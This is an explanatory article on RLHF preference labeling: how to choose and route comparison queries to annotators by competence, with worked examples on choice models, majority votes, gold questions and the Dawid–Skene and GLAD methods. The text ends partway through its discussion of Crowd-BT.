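# Routing comparison queries to the annotators best able to judge them

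## Comparison queries and the people who answer them

A comparison query is a request to judge which of two outputs for the same task is better. The outputs might be two chatbot answers, two summaries of an article, or two clips of a simulated robot trying to walk. The annotator who answers the query (also called a teacher, labeler or expert in papers) can be a person or another AI system. AI developers collect these answers in bulk and train models to produce the kind of output that annotators choose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators differ in what they can judge. For example, a physician will spot the better of two answers about drug doses more often than a lawyer will. Routing means choosing which annotator answers each comparison query.

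The method suits tasks where people recognize a good result but cannot write a rule for one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, with about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

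Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process. The other parts include instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Comparisons cover much of what a program can't check, such as whether a story holds the reader's attention. Lambert also notes that annotators can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

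### From one answer to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of chatbots. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check recent sources. The annotator chose the second answer, which was correct because Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018. Someone who had stopped following South African politics in 2017 might well have chosen the first, and the label would still have recorded only which answer won.

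Some datasets record more than that. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, three to five people judged each pair independently. They used a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no step for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. Developers often discard this extra detail. Lambert points out that early RLHF work on language models collected finely graded preferences and then reduced them to a binary signal for training.

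The labels are used to train a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Suppose an early version scores the Zuma answer at 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer at 0.2. The standard formula (given below) converts that difference into a 43% chance that an annotator picks Ramaphosa. Because the annotator did pick Ramaphosa, the training algorithm changes the model's weights to raise that answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. It does this by reducing −log(probability of the choice actually made), which here is −log(0.43), or about 0.85. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

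Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had contractors rank four to nine outputs at once, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. A reward model trained on enough pairs can score outputs that no annotator has seen.

The last step needs no annotators. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they rely on the same assumption about how annotators choose.

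### How an annotator chooses

That assumption is a formula. Call the difference in true score between outputs i and j the reward gap. Then

P(annotator prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × reward gap))

The rationality parameter β determines how strongly the annotator's choices depend on the gap. At β = 0 the annotator is guessing, and as β grows the annotator picks the better output more reliably. Fixing β at 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

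One way to derive the formula is to assume that the annotator perceives each output's reward with random error and picks the one whose reward seems higher. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives this derivation with errors drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which yields the expression above, where β is the inverse of the errors' spread.

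The formula gives these chances of picking the better output:

| Reward gap | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 99.99% |

An annotator with β = 3 is right 95% of the time when the gap is 1, but only 65% of the time when it is 0.2. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that the formula probably works as well as it does because it predicts more mistakes on harder comparisons. This dependence on difficulty also makes raw accuracy a misleading measure of an annotator. An annotator with β = 1 who gets pairs with a gap of 3 scores the same 95% as one with β = 3 who gets pairs with a gap of 1, because only the product of β and the gap enters the formula.

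The formula overestimates people's accuracy on easy pairs. In the table, a good annotator almost never errs when the gap is large, but people misread, get bored and click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random regardless of the gap, which caps accuracy at 95%.

A deeper difficulty is that the formula treats every departure from the reward ordering as error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the usual method: that the annotator has a preference at all, that the task captures it, and that pooling answers recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Some disagreement comes from differing values, not from any annotator's error. Competence can therefore be judged only against a standard, here the one the developers are trying to teach. It is how reliably an annotator picks the output that better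 meets that standard on a given kind of question. Freedman and colleagues likewise restrict their work to annotators who share one set of values and differ in how well they apply it.

### One annotator or many

Most training pipelines fix β at 1 for everybody, which in effect amounts to treating every answer as if it came from a single annotator with a single level of noise. The loss function that Ouyang and colleagues used has terms for the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output but none for the annotator, so a guess carries the same weight as an expert's considered answer. Freedman and colleagues write that almost all deployed systems rely on this assumption, even though the developers of several well-known ones found that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. The contractors who labeled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another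 about 73% of the time.

Pooling can cause errors that are easy to miss. Suppose half the annotators guess (β = 0) and half are good (β = 3). On pairs with a gap of 1, this pool picks the better output 73% of the time, the same as a pool in which everyone has β = 1. On pairs with a gap of 3, the uniform pool would pick the better output 95% of the time, but the guessers hold the mixed pool down to 75%. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for everyone will infer a gap of about 1.1 from that 75%. It still ranks the outputs correctly, but it scores a large improvement as barely better than a small one, and reinforcement learning uses the scores. No single β fixes this, because one annotator of this kind cannot represent a mixture of them, as shown by a proof that Freedman and colleagues cite.

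Filtering by agreement removes careless answers, but it can also remove informed ones. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the three answers that agreed most with each other. If only one of five annotators understood the question, this filter could remove that annotator's answer.

Some recent work drops the assumption. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator and uses the scores to adjust the size of the training updates. This requires knowing who gave which answer, and not every public dataset records that. For example, HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia release, has no annotator IDs.

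Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three nested models. The first is the standard assumption, with one β for everyone. The second has a separate β for each annotator, so some people can be more reliable than others, but each person is equally reliable on every subject. The third has a separate β for each annotator and subject. It reduces to the second model if each person's βs are equal across subjects, and to the first if everyone's βs are equal too.

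This example has five kinds of annotator: a physician, a lawyer, an engineer, a pool of generalists, and an AI judge (a language model that answers comparison queries). The βs below are invented, and the figures in brackets are accuracies at a reward gap of 1.

| | Medicine | Law | Engineering | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 3 (95%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) | 73% |
| Lawyer | 0.5 (62%) | 3 (95%) | 0.5 (62%) | 73% |
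| Engineer | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) | 3 (95%) | 73% |
| Each generalist | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) | 73% |
| AI judge | 2 (88%) | 1.5 (82%) | 2.5 (92%) | 87% |

With one β per annotator and equal numbers of questions in each subject, the three specialists are indistinguishable from a generalist. A router optimized only for accuracy would then send every question to the AI judge and get 87% right. It would get 95% right with a separate β for each annotator in each subject, because it would send each question to the matching specialist. Real annotators will rarely divide so neatly by subject, and whether they differ enough to matter has to be checked case by case.

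The richer model also requires estimating fifteen βs here instead of five, which is a serious problem at the scale of a real dataset. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, which has about 40,000 comparisons. At three to five answers per comparison, each person gave roughly 20 to 30 answers on average, which is little evidence for estimating even one β per person, however β is measured.

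Subject categories can also be too coarse. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β vary with each pair of outputs, and in its simulations some pairs fall outside every annotator's expertise. This might happen with a question about a hospital's liability for a software fault in an infusion pump, because a physician, a lawyer and an engineer would each understand only part of it.

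Developers already do a rough version of subject routing when they hire. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the relevant language for non-English questions. These qualifications serve as a proxy for a measured β. The market for specialists is large. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the startup Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. AI judges have been answering comparison queries for public datasets since at least 2023, though Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI answers used to train the latest models is unknown.

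### What a router can choose

The oldest part of the problem is deciding which comparisons to ask about. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on overlapping samples of the data and sent annotators the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, without considering which annotator should judge each pair. This variation was a crude measure of uncertainty, and selecting pairs by it made the results worse on some tasks.

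In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) drew pairs of outputs at random, assumed that every annotator's β was known, and had an algorithm pick the annotator for each pair. This is routing in the narrow sense. The choice of question and the choice of annotator affect each other. For example, a question about two closely matched drug regimens may be worth asking only if the physician is free. Liu and colleagues therefore select the question and the annotator together.

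A system could also choose whether to ask at all, but most deployed systems collect a fixed batch of comparisons and fit the reward model afterwards, so nobody weighs the value of the next answer against its price. In the setup that Freedman and colleagues study, every query has a cost, and at each step the system can either pay for an answer or act on its current estimates. If the reward model already scores one answer about headache tablets well above another, and the gap is well supported, a physician's opinion will probably change nothing, and the money is better spent on another question or saved.

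## Deciding whether to route at all

A router costs money before it improves any labels, because someone has to measure what each annotator can judge, keep specialists available, and maintain the software that matches them to questions. The expense is worthwhile only if annotators differ in competence and those differences depend on the subject. Routing can't determine which of two annotators is right if they disagree only because they want different things from a chatbot.

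A team can run a pilot to check whether some annotators judge better than others, and whether that depends on the subject. It gives every kind of annotator it could hire the same comparisons from each subject, then scores their choices against answers it trusts. If everyone scores about the same, random assignment is fine. If the same people score highest in every subject, the team should hire more people like them and skip the router. Routing helps when the ranking changes from one subject to the next.

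In the earlier example with the physician, lawyer and engineer, perfect routing beat the AI judge by eight points. A router that picked the wrong specialist a quarter of the time would only match the AI judge.

### The first demonstration

Daniels-Koch and Freedman ran the first experiment on choosing annotators for RLHF. Their simulated agents learned two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four programs stood in for the annotators. Each program's β peaked in one region of the task, its specialty, and fell off along a bell curve for clips further from that region. The researchers spaced the specialties evenly so that, for any two similar clips, at least one program was reliable enough to learn from.

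For each pair of clips, the learning algorithm sent the question either to a random program or to the one with the highest β for that pair. The scores below are means and standard deviations over five runs, and a perfect episode earns 1,000 points.

| Who answers, and which pairs | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random annotator, pairs the reward models disagree on | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
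| Most expert annotator, same kind of pairs | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert annotator, pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert annotator, a mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

On the walking task, the gain from choosing the expert is far larger than the variation between runs. On the pole task, the 360-point difference could plausibly be due to chance, since it is only about 1.7 times its standard error, with five runs per condition and widely varying results.

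The last two rows test a way to avoid pairs outside every program's specialty. Two similar clips are more likely to fall within one program's specialty. Choosing only such pairs helped a little with walking but hurt pole balancing, possibly because the reward model learns very little from near-identical clips. Mixing the two criteria gave the best pole-balancing score.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm the true β of every program for every pair, so it did not have to estimate expertise. They point out that nobody could supply these values for real people. Their scores therefore estimate the value of perfect routing when every annotator is a specialist. The baseline was also weak, because a random choice among four evenly spaced specialists finds the best one only a quarter of the time. The experiment left out a stronger alternative available to teams with real annotators, which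 is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer.

### One specialist or several generalists

Suppose each generalist picks the better output 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three of three generalists are right 42% of the time (0.75³), and exactly two are right another 42% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25). A majority vote of three is therefore right 84% of the time. The same calculation for larger groups, and for weaker generalists, gives these figures:

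| Generalists voting | Each right 75% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 84% | 65% |
| 5 | 90% | 68% |
| 7 | 93% | 71% |
| 9 | 95% | 73% |

One specialist who is right 90% of the time is as accurate as a vote among about five generalists from the middle column. The specialist is the better buy only if they charge less than five times as much per answer as a generalist.

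*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a large preference dataset, reports that its labeling vendor set rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the annotator's education and country. Even if a specialist earns the top rate and a generalist the bottom one, the specialist costs 3.2 times as much per hour, so one specialist is cheaper than five generalists if they all work at the same speed. If the specialist takes twice as long over each question, each answer costs 6.4 times as much, and five generalists are cheaper.

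In difficult subjects, the right-hand column is the main concern. It would take about 40 generalists with 60% accuracy to match the specialist, and if they are guessing, no number is enough. On questions where most people prefer the wrong answer because it sounds better, extra voters make the majority more likely to be wrong. Voting is a good substitute for a specialist on questions that generalists can mostly answer, but a poor one where a team would most want a specialist.

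A majority vote can also be less accurate than a specialist the team already has. On a medical question with a reward gap of 1, the physician is right 95% of the time, and the lawyer and engineer are each right 62% of the time. A majority vote of all three is right only 84% of the time.

All these figures assume independent errors, but annotators who share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early project that trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, provides some evidence from real votes. Single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77%, compared with the 81% the formula would give.

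Shared errors might explain the shortfall, but so might errors in the researchers' own judgments, since the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Two people who are each right 84% of the time, with independent errors, would agree about that often. If the researchers were that accurate and all comparisons were equally hard, three independent voters would reach about 78% agreement with them. The observed 77% is therefore poor evidence of correlated errors.

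The summarization team usually did not pay for specialists, and usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Leaving out workers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Training on many comparisons already averages out some of the noise, so a cleaner label at triple the price is worth buying only if it helps more than three ordinary labels would. However, the team did not test replacing weak annotators' answers with better ones, which could have a different effect from discarding them.

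### Competence or taste

Freedman and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% to 37% between annotators and researchers, but these rates are weak evidence of who is competent, so they don't by themselves show that a project needs better annotators.

The low end comes from the summarization project, where labelers disagreed with researchers on 23% of one subset of comparisons. The researchers disagreed with one another on 27% of the same subset, so there is no sign that they would have been better annotators. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from oversights or unclear criteria, although some of the increase may have come from researchers deferring to their colleagues.

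The high end comes from an Anthropic project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Raw agreement flatters annotators, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

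With two options and a 50% chance of agreeing by luck, 63% agreement gives a κ of only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. James notes that low scores can reflect unclear instructions, too little training or a subjective task. The Anthropic project had at least two of these. The researchers largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing dead links. Instructing them to click the links and paying them for the extra time might fix this, but hiring a physician would not.

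*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several annotators' answers for each pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent, it found opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Over 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the outputs contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

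One of their examples is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and no qualification would make someone a better judge of which length is right. Another prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One of the answers gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, a mistake that a mathematician would catch at once but most other people would miss.

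The error figures may be too low because Zhang and colleagues sorted the disagreements themselves and could have missed mistakes that only a specialist would notice. A disagreement that seems to be about length might really be about a wrong dose in the longer answer.

A better check is to compare how often two experts agree with how often an expert and a crowdworker agree. MultiPref's design allows this because, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four annotators on each pair held a graduate degree in the relevant field and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. If the two rates are the same, subject expertise probably makes little difference. If experts agree with each other more, the two groups differ systematically. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes the same distinction between systematic and random variation, because a model can learn only from systematic variation.

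A systematic difference between groups of annotators can still be one of taste. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers on supportive conversations. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a response dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. One crowdworker's disagreement is weak evidence of a group difference, but the study also found consistent differences in how the two groups read the criteria. Whether the crowdworkers were wrong depends on what the developers want from the model. The experts are more competent to judge whether it meets professional standards of support, but the crowdworkers may be the better guide to whether it comforts ordinary people.

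Asking the same question twice helps to find annotators who have neither expertise nor a settled taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator in the PRISM dataset who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to the annotator having no real preference and 32% to preferences made up on the spot. In a separate dataset of harm ratings, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a team can't screen for it with a questionnaire.

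Repeated questions also have a limitation, because consistent answers rule out guessing but don't distinguish taste from error. A person who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developers meant "easy to act on" will give the same answer next week, and so will a person with a firm but mistaken belief about drug doses.

### Choosing who votes

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators want a chatbot to give blunt answers to political questions and 40 want balanced ones. A team estimates each person's competence from how often they agree with the majority. The 40 get low scores, the router stops sending them questions, and the next batch of labels is nearly unanimous, even though nobody has changed their mind. The team has settled a dispute about values by choosing who labels, perhaps without noticing the dispute. Freedman and colleagues assume that annotators share the same values. They leave the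 problem of combining different values to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to tell when to choose annotators by competence. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. These roles call for different annotators, as the table below shows. The questions and roles in the table are Coyne's, and the last column applies them to routing.

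| Question | Annotators' role | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Whoever is most competent in medicine |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgment | Whoever best predicts the designers' choice |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community standards | A sample of the community |
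| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | A random, representative group |

Routing by competence suits the first two rows. In the second, competence means agreeing with the developers. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened applicants partly on agreement with their own labels. In the last two rows, such screening would remove the people whose views the team needs.

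A single comparison can involve several rows. An answer about vaccines, for example, has both facts and a tone. Coyne recommends separate annotation pipelines for such qualities, which would let a physician judge the facts while other people judge the tone. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each judgment counts.

For questions of the last two kinds, a team can choose annotators who hold a range of views. In *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence*, van der Meer (2025) tested several rules for this on tasks where people label single texts rather than compare two. The aim was to predict the full spread of people's answers. At each step the system picked some texts and then one annotator for each. One rule chose the person who had most often given the rarest label. Another chose the person whose earlier texts were least like the new one. A third chose the person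 whose record of texts and labels was least like everyone else's.

The clearest results came from a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations with about 73 safety ratings each. The most efficient rule needed 38% fewer ratings than training on the whole dataset, but choosing annotators at random needed 37% fewer, so almost all of the reduction came from collecting ratings one at a time. The rules had more effect on whose views the model captured. For the tenth of annotators whom the model predicted worst, the third rule cut the mismatch between predicted and actual answers from 0.45 to 0.37, where 0 is a perfect match, but it raised the average mismatch across conversations from 0.10 to 0.14. On two other datasets, with only three or four labels per text, the rules made little difference because there were few annotators to choose from.

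Much of the work of representing people happens at recruitment, before any routing. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends methods from survey research: define the target population, fill quotas for each group, and reweight the answers to match the population. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes 3,603 people from five countries, who were asked for their own opinions rather than for judgments against a rubric. Coyne also discusses jury learning, a method that models each annotator separately and requires the developer to choose openly which groups decide, and in what proportions.

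### A decision procedure

1. Write down the standard for each quality the annotators will judge. Where the standard is what a community thinks, or where the public should decide, recruit a representative group and do not route by competence.
2. For the remaining qualities, run a pilot in which every kind of annotator answers the same comparisons in each subject. Repeat some of the questions a week later.
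3. Read the disagreements. If many come from ambiguous prompts, vague criteria or skipped checks, rewrite the instructions and run the pilot again.
4. Compare the rankings across subjects. If the annotators are about equally good, assign questions at random. If the same ones lead everywhere, hire more like them.
5. If the leaders change with the subject, count how many generalists it takes to match each specialist by majority vote. Use the pilot's actual votes, because the formula assumes independent errors.
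6. Route a subject to its specialist if one specialist answer, plus a share of the cost of running the router, is cheaper than that many generalist answers. Otherwise use the vote, or collect single labels on more comparisons.

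## Estimating who is competent at what

A router needs a number for each annotator in each subject, either an accuracy or a β. Teams can estimate it in four ways, which differ mainly in what they require. Credentials require no answers from the annotator. Gold questions require a trusted answer key, agreement requires several people to answer the same question, and joint estimation requires a large dataset and a reward model.

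### Credentials and self-report

The quickest way to estimate an annotator's competence is to read their CV. Checking a degree costs little, though annotators with degrees are paid more, and it works before anyone has answered a question. But a degree doesn't measure an annotator's accuracy or distinguish one physician from another. A cardiologist may be no better than a careful generalist on a question about eczema.

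Another credential on crowdsourcing platforms is the approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that customers accepted. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, accepted only workers with a rating of at least 95%. This threshold probably screens out careless workers better than it identifies experts, since the past tasks could have been about anything.

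Annotators can also rate their own competence on each question. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which people with different backgrounds judge how much solar power a local electricity grid can absorb, and state their confidence each time. Some systems also let annotators decline a question. Self-ratings are more precise than a degree, because a physician can admit to knowing little about eczema. However, someone who misremembers a dose will be confident and wrong. A team can correct for this by checking how often "certain" answers turn out to be right. If 70% of them are right, the router should treat "certain" answers as 70% reliable.

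Reading behavior is another clue to competence. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them, and three people judged each pair. Annotators who reread an answer tended to agree more with the others, while long reading times went with lower agreement. But a long reading time may only mean that the question was hard, and annotators who agree can still be wrong.

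Freedman and colleagues warn that competence scores could track seniority, education or cultural background, so that the system rarely consults some groups. Scores based on credentials do this by design, which is a good reason to replace them with scores measured from annotators' answers as those come in.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a comparison whose right answer the team already knows. The team mixes unmarked gold questions in with ordinary ones and estimates each annotator's competence from the share of gold questions they answer correctly. To estimate competence by subject, the team uses a separate set of gold questions for each subject.

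The estimate is less precise than it looks. If an annotator gets 80 out of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%. (Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give 74% to 86% for the same case, which is slightly too narrow.) Two annotators with true accuracies of p₁ and p₂ each need to answer about this many gold questions before a team can tell them apart:

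n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the conventional 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and 80% chance of detecting a real one. For accuracies of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 questions per annotator in each subject. With only 20 questions each, the weaker annotator will score at least as well as the stronger one a quarter of the time.

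The difficulty of the questions matters as much as their number. The table below applies the same formula to an annotator with β = 1 and one with β = 3.

| Reward gap of the gold questions | Accuracy at β = 1 | Accuracy at β = 3 | Questions needed per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% | about 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | about 40 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% | about 160 |

Questions of middling difficulty are by far the most useful for estimating competence, but the ones a team can be sure of the answers to are usually easy. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) suggest that a team without experts could treat a pair as gold if more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This is cheap, but it selects questions that nearly everyone can answer, which can't reveal who has special knowledge.

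The answer key is more likely to contain errors when the gold questions are harder. Suppose the key is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the annotators' mistakes. An annotator who is right 90% of the time will then match the key 82% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time will match it 74% of the time. The difference shrinks from ten points to eight, and the number of questions needed to tell them apart doubles to about 420.

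Testing specialists this way is expensive. If a careful medical comparison takes five minutes, testing one annotator in one subject with 200 comparisons takes almost 17 hours and costs $1,500 at $90 an hour. The answers also add little to the reward model's training data, because the team already knew them. More control questions give better scores for the workers but leave fewer answers for the questions the team wants answered. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) studies this trade-off for estimates of quantities such as prices.

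### Agreement with other annotators

A team without an answer key can assess annotators by checking them against each other. The simplest method is to give several annotators the same comparisons and score each person by how often they agree with the rest. This overlap makes each comparison cost several times as much.

The agreement rate between two annotators can't show whether one of them is an expert. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%, they will also agree on 68%. A third annotator helps, because an expert will usually agree with the third person more often than a weaker annotator does.

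Even with three or more annotators, a simple agreement score weights every colleague's opinion equally, so disagreeing with a guesser lowers an annotator's score as much as disagreeing with an expert.

### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a solution to this problem for medical records, where several doctors might take the same patient's history and write down different things, and nobody knows which version is right. The true answers and the doctors' accuracies are each easy to estimate once the other is known. The method therefore starts with a rough guess at the answers, uses it to estimate each doctor's accuracy, then uses those accuracies to re-estimate the answers, and repeats.

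Suppose a physician, a generalist and a lawyer all judge the same 20 medical comparisons. The computer isn't given their professions. The last column comes from step 3 below.

| Who disagreed | Number of comparisons | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 99.6% |
| Only the lawyer | 5 | 96% |
| Only the generalist | 4 | 93% |
| Only the physician | 1 | 39% |

1. **Guess the answers.** Take the majority's choice on every comparison.
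2. **Score the annotators against those guesses.** The physician matches 19 of 20 (95%), the generalist 16 (80%) and the lawyer 15 (75%).
3. **Guess the answers again, using the scores.** Take the comparison where the physician was outvoted. If the physician is right, the other two are wrong, which has a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0475. If the majority is right, the likelihood is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.03. The probability that the physician is right is therefore 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.03), or 61%, and the best guess for that comparison changes.
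4. **Score the annotators again.** Each annotator now gets partial credit. On the disputed comparison the physician earns 0.61 of a point and the other two earn 0.39 each. The new scores are 96%, 77% and 71%.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the scores stop changing. This is the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Here it ends with the physician at 100%, the generalist at 75% and the lawyer at 70%. The 100% is not credible, because with so few comparisons the algorithm has in effect treated the physician's answers as correct and scored the others by how often they agreed with the physician. Passonneau and Carpenter reduce this problem by adding a small fraction of an imaginary answer to every count, which keeps the scores away from 0% and 100%.

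The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can detect annotators who favor one side. If someone clicks the left-hand output 90% of the time, whatever it contains, the method will estimate the same rate of left clicks whether the left or the right output is better. That person's choices will therefore have no effect on the estimated answers. An annotator who favors the left but is still influenced by which output is better provides some information, and the method corrects for the bias.

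Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence. The labels cost less than half as much as those from trained annotators, and most had high estimated certainty, even for words that the trained annotators had often disagreed on. Preference datasets rarely have nearly as many annotators per item. Where each comparison has only one annotator's answer, as in most of the summarization project's data, the basic method has no other answers to compare it with.

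Its main weakness is shared error, as with majority votes. If the generalist and the lawyer are both swayed by confident-sounding answers, they will agree with each other, and the physician will look less competent. The calculation can't detect this. If the lawyer and the physician had swapped answers in the example, the lawyer would have received the 100%.

### Hard questions and pairwise comparisons

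Dawid and Skene's method treats all questions as equally difficult. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty estimate for each question in a model called GLAD:

P(annotator is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

This has the same form as the choice formula for comparisons, with ability in place of β and easiness in place of the reward gap. GLAD estimates ability and easiness, along with the true answers, by the same kind of alternation. The team can also include gold questions and fix their known answers, which improves the other estimates.

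Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half easy and half hard. Everyone labeled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4%, and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but a majority vote of 50 labelers in that ratio would almost never be wrong. The results make sense only if the ratio is reversed, with about two good labelers among the 50.

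That makes it a good test for routing, where the task is often to find a few experts in a crowd. Averaged over all the images, the bad labelers were right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%. Given accurate estimates of those averages, a method that ignores difficulty would give a good labeler's vote about three times the weight of a bad labeler's, when on the hard images it should get about 18 times the weight.

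The gain on real data was smaller. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers whether 160 photographs showed smiles of real enjoyment. GLAD's labels agreed with those of certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote, a difference of ten photographs. GLAD gives each annotator a single ability score for all subjects, so a team that wants to route by subject would have to run it separately for each subject.

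Chen and colleagues adapted the approach to comparisons. In their model, Crowd-BT, every item has a score, and every annotator has a quality η, which is the probability that they report the true preference instead of its opposite. If p is the probability that item i beats item j under the Bradley–Terry model, then

P(annotator prefers i to j) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

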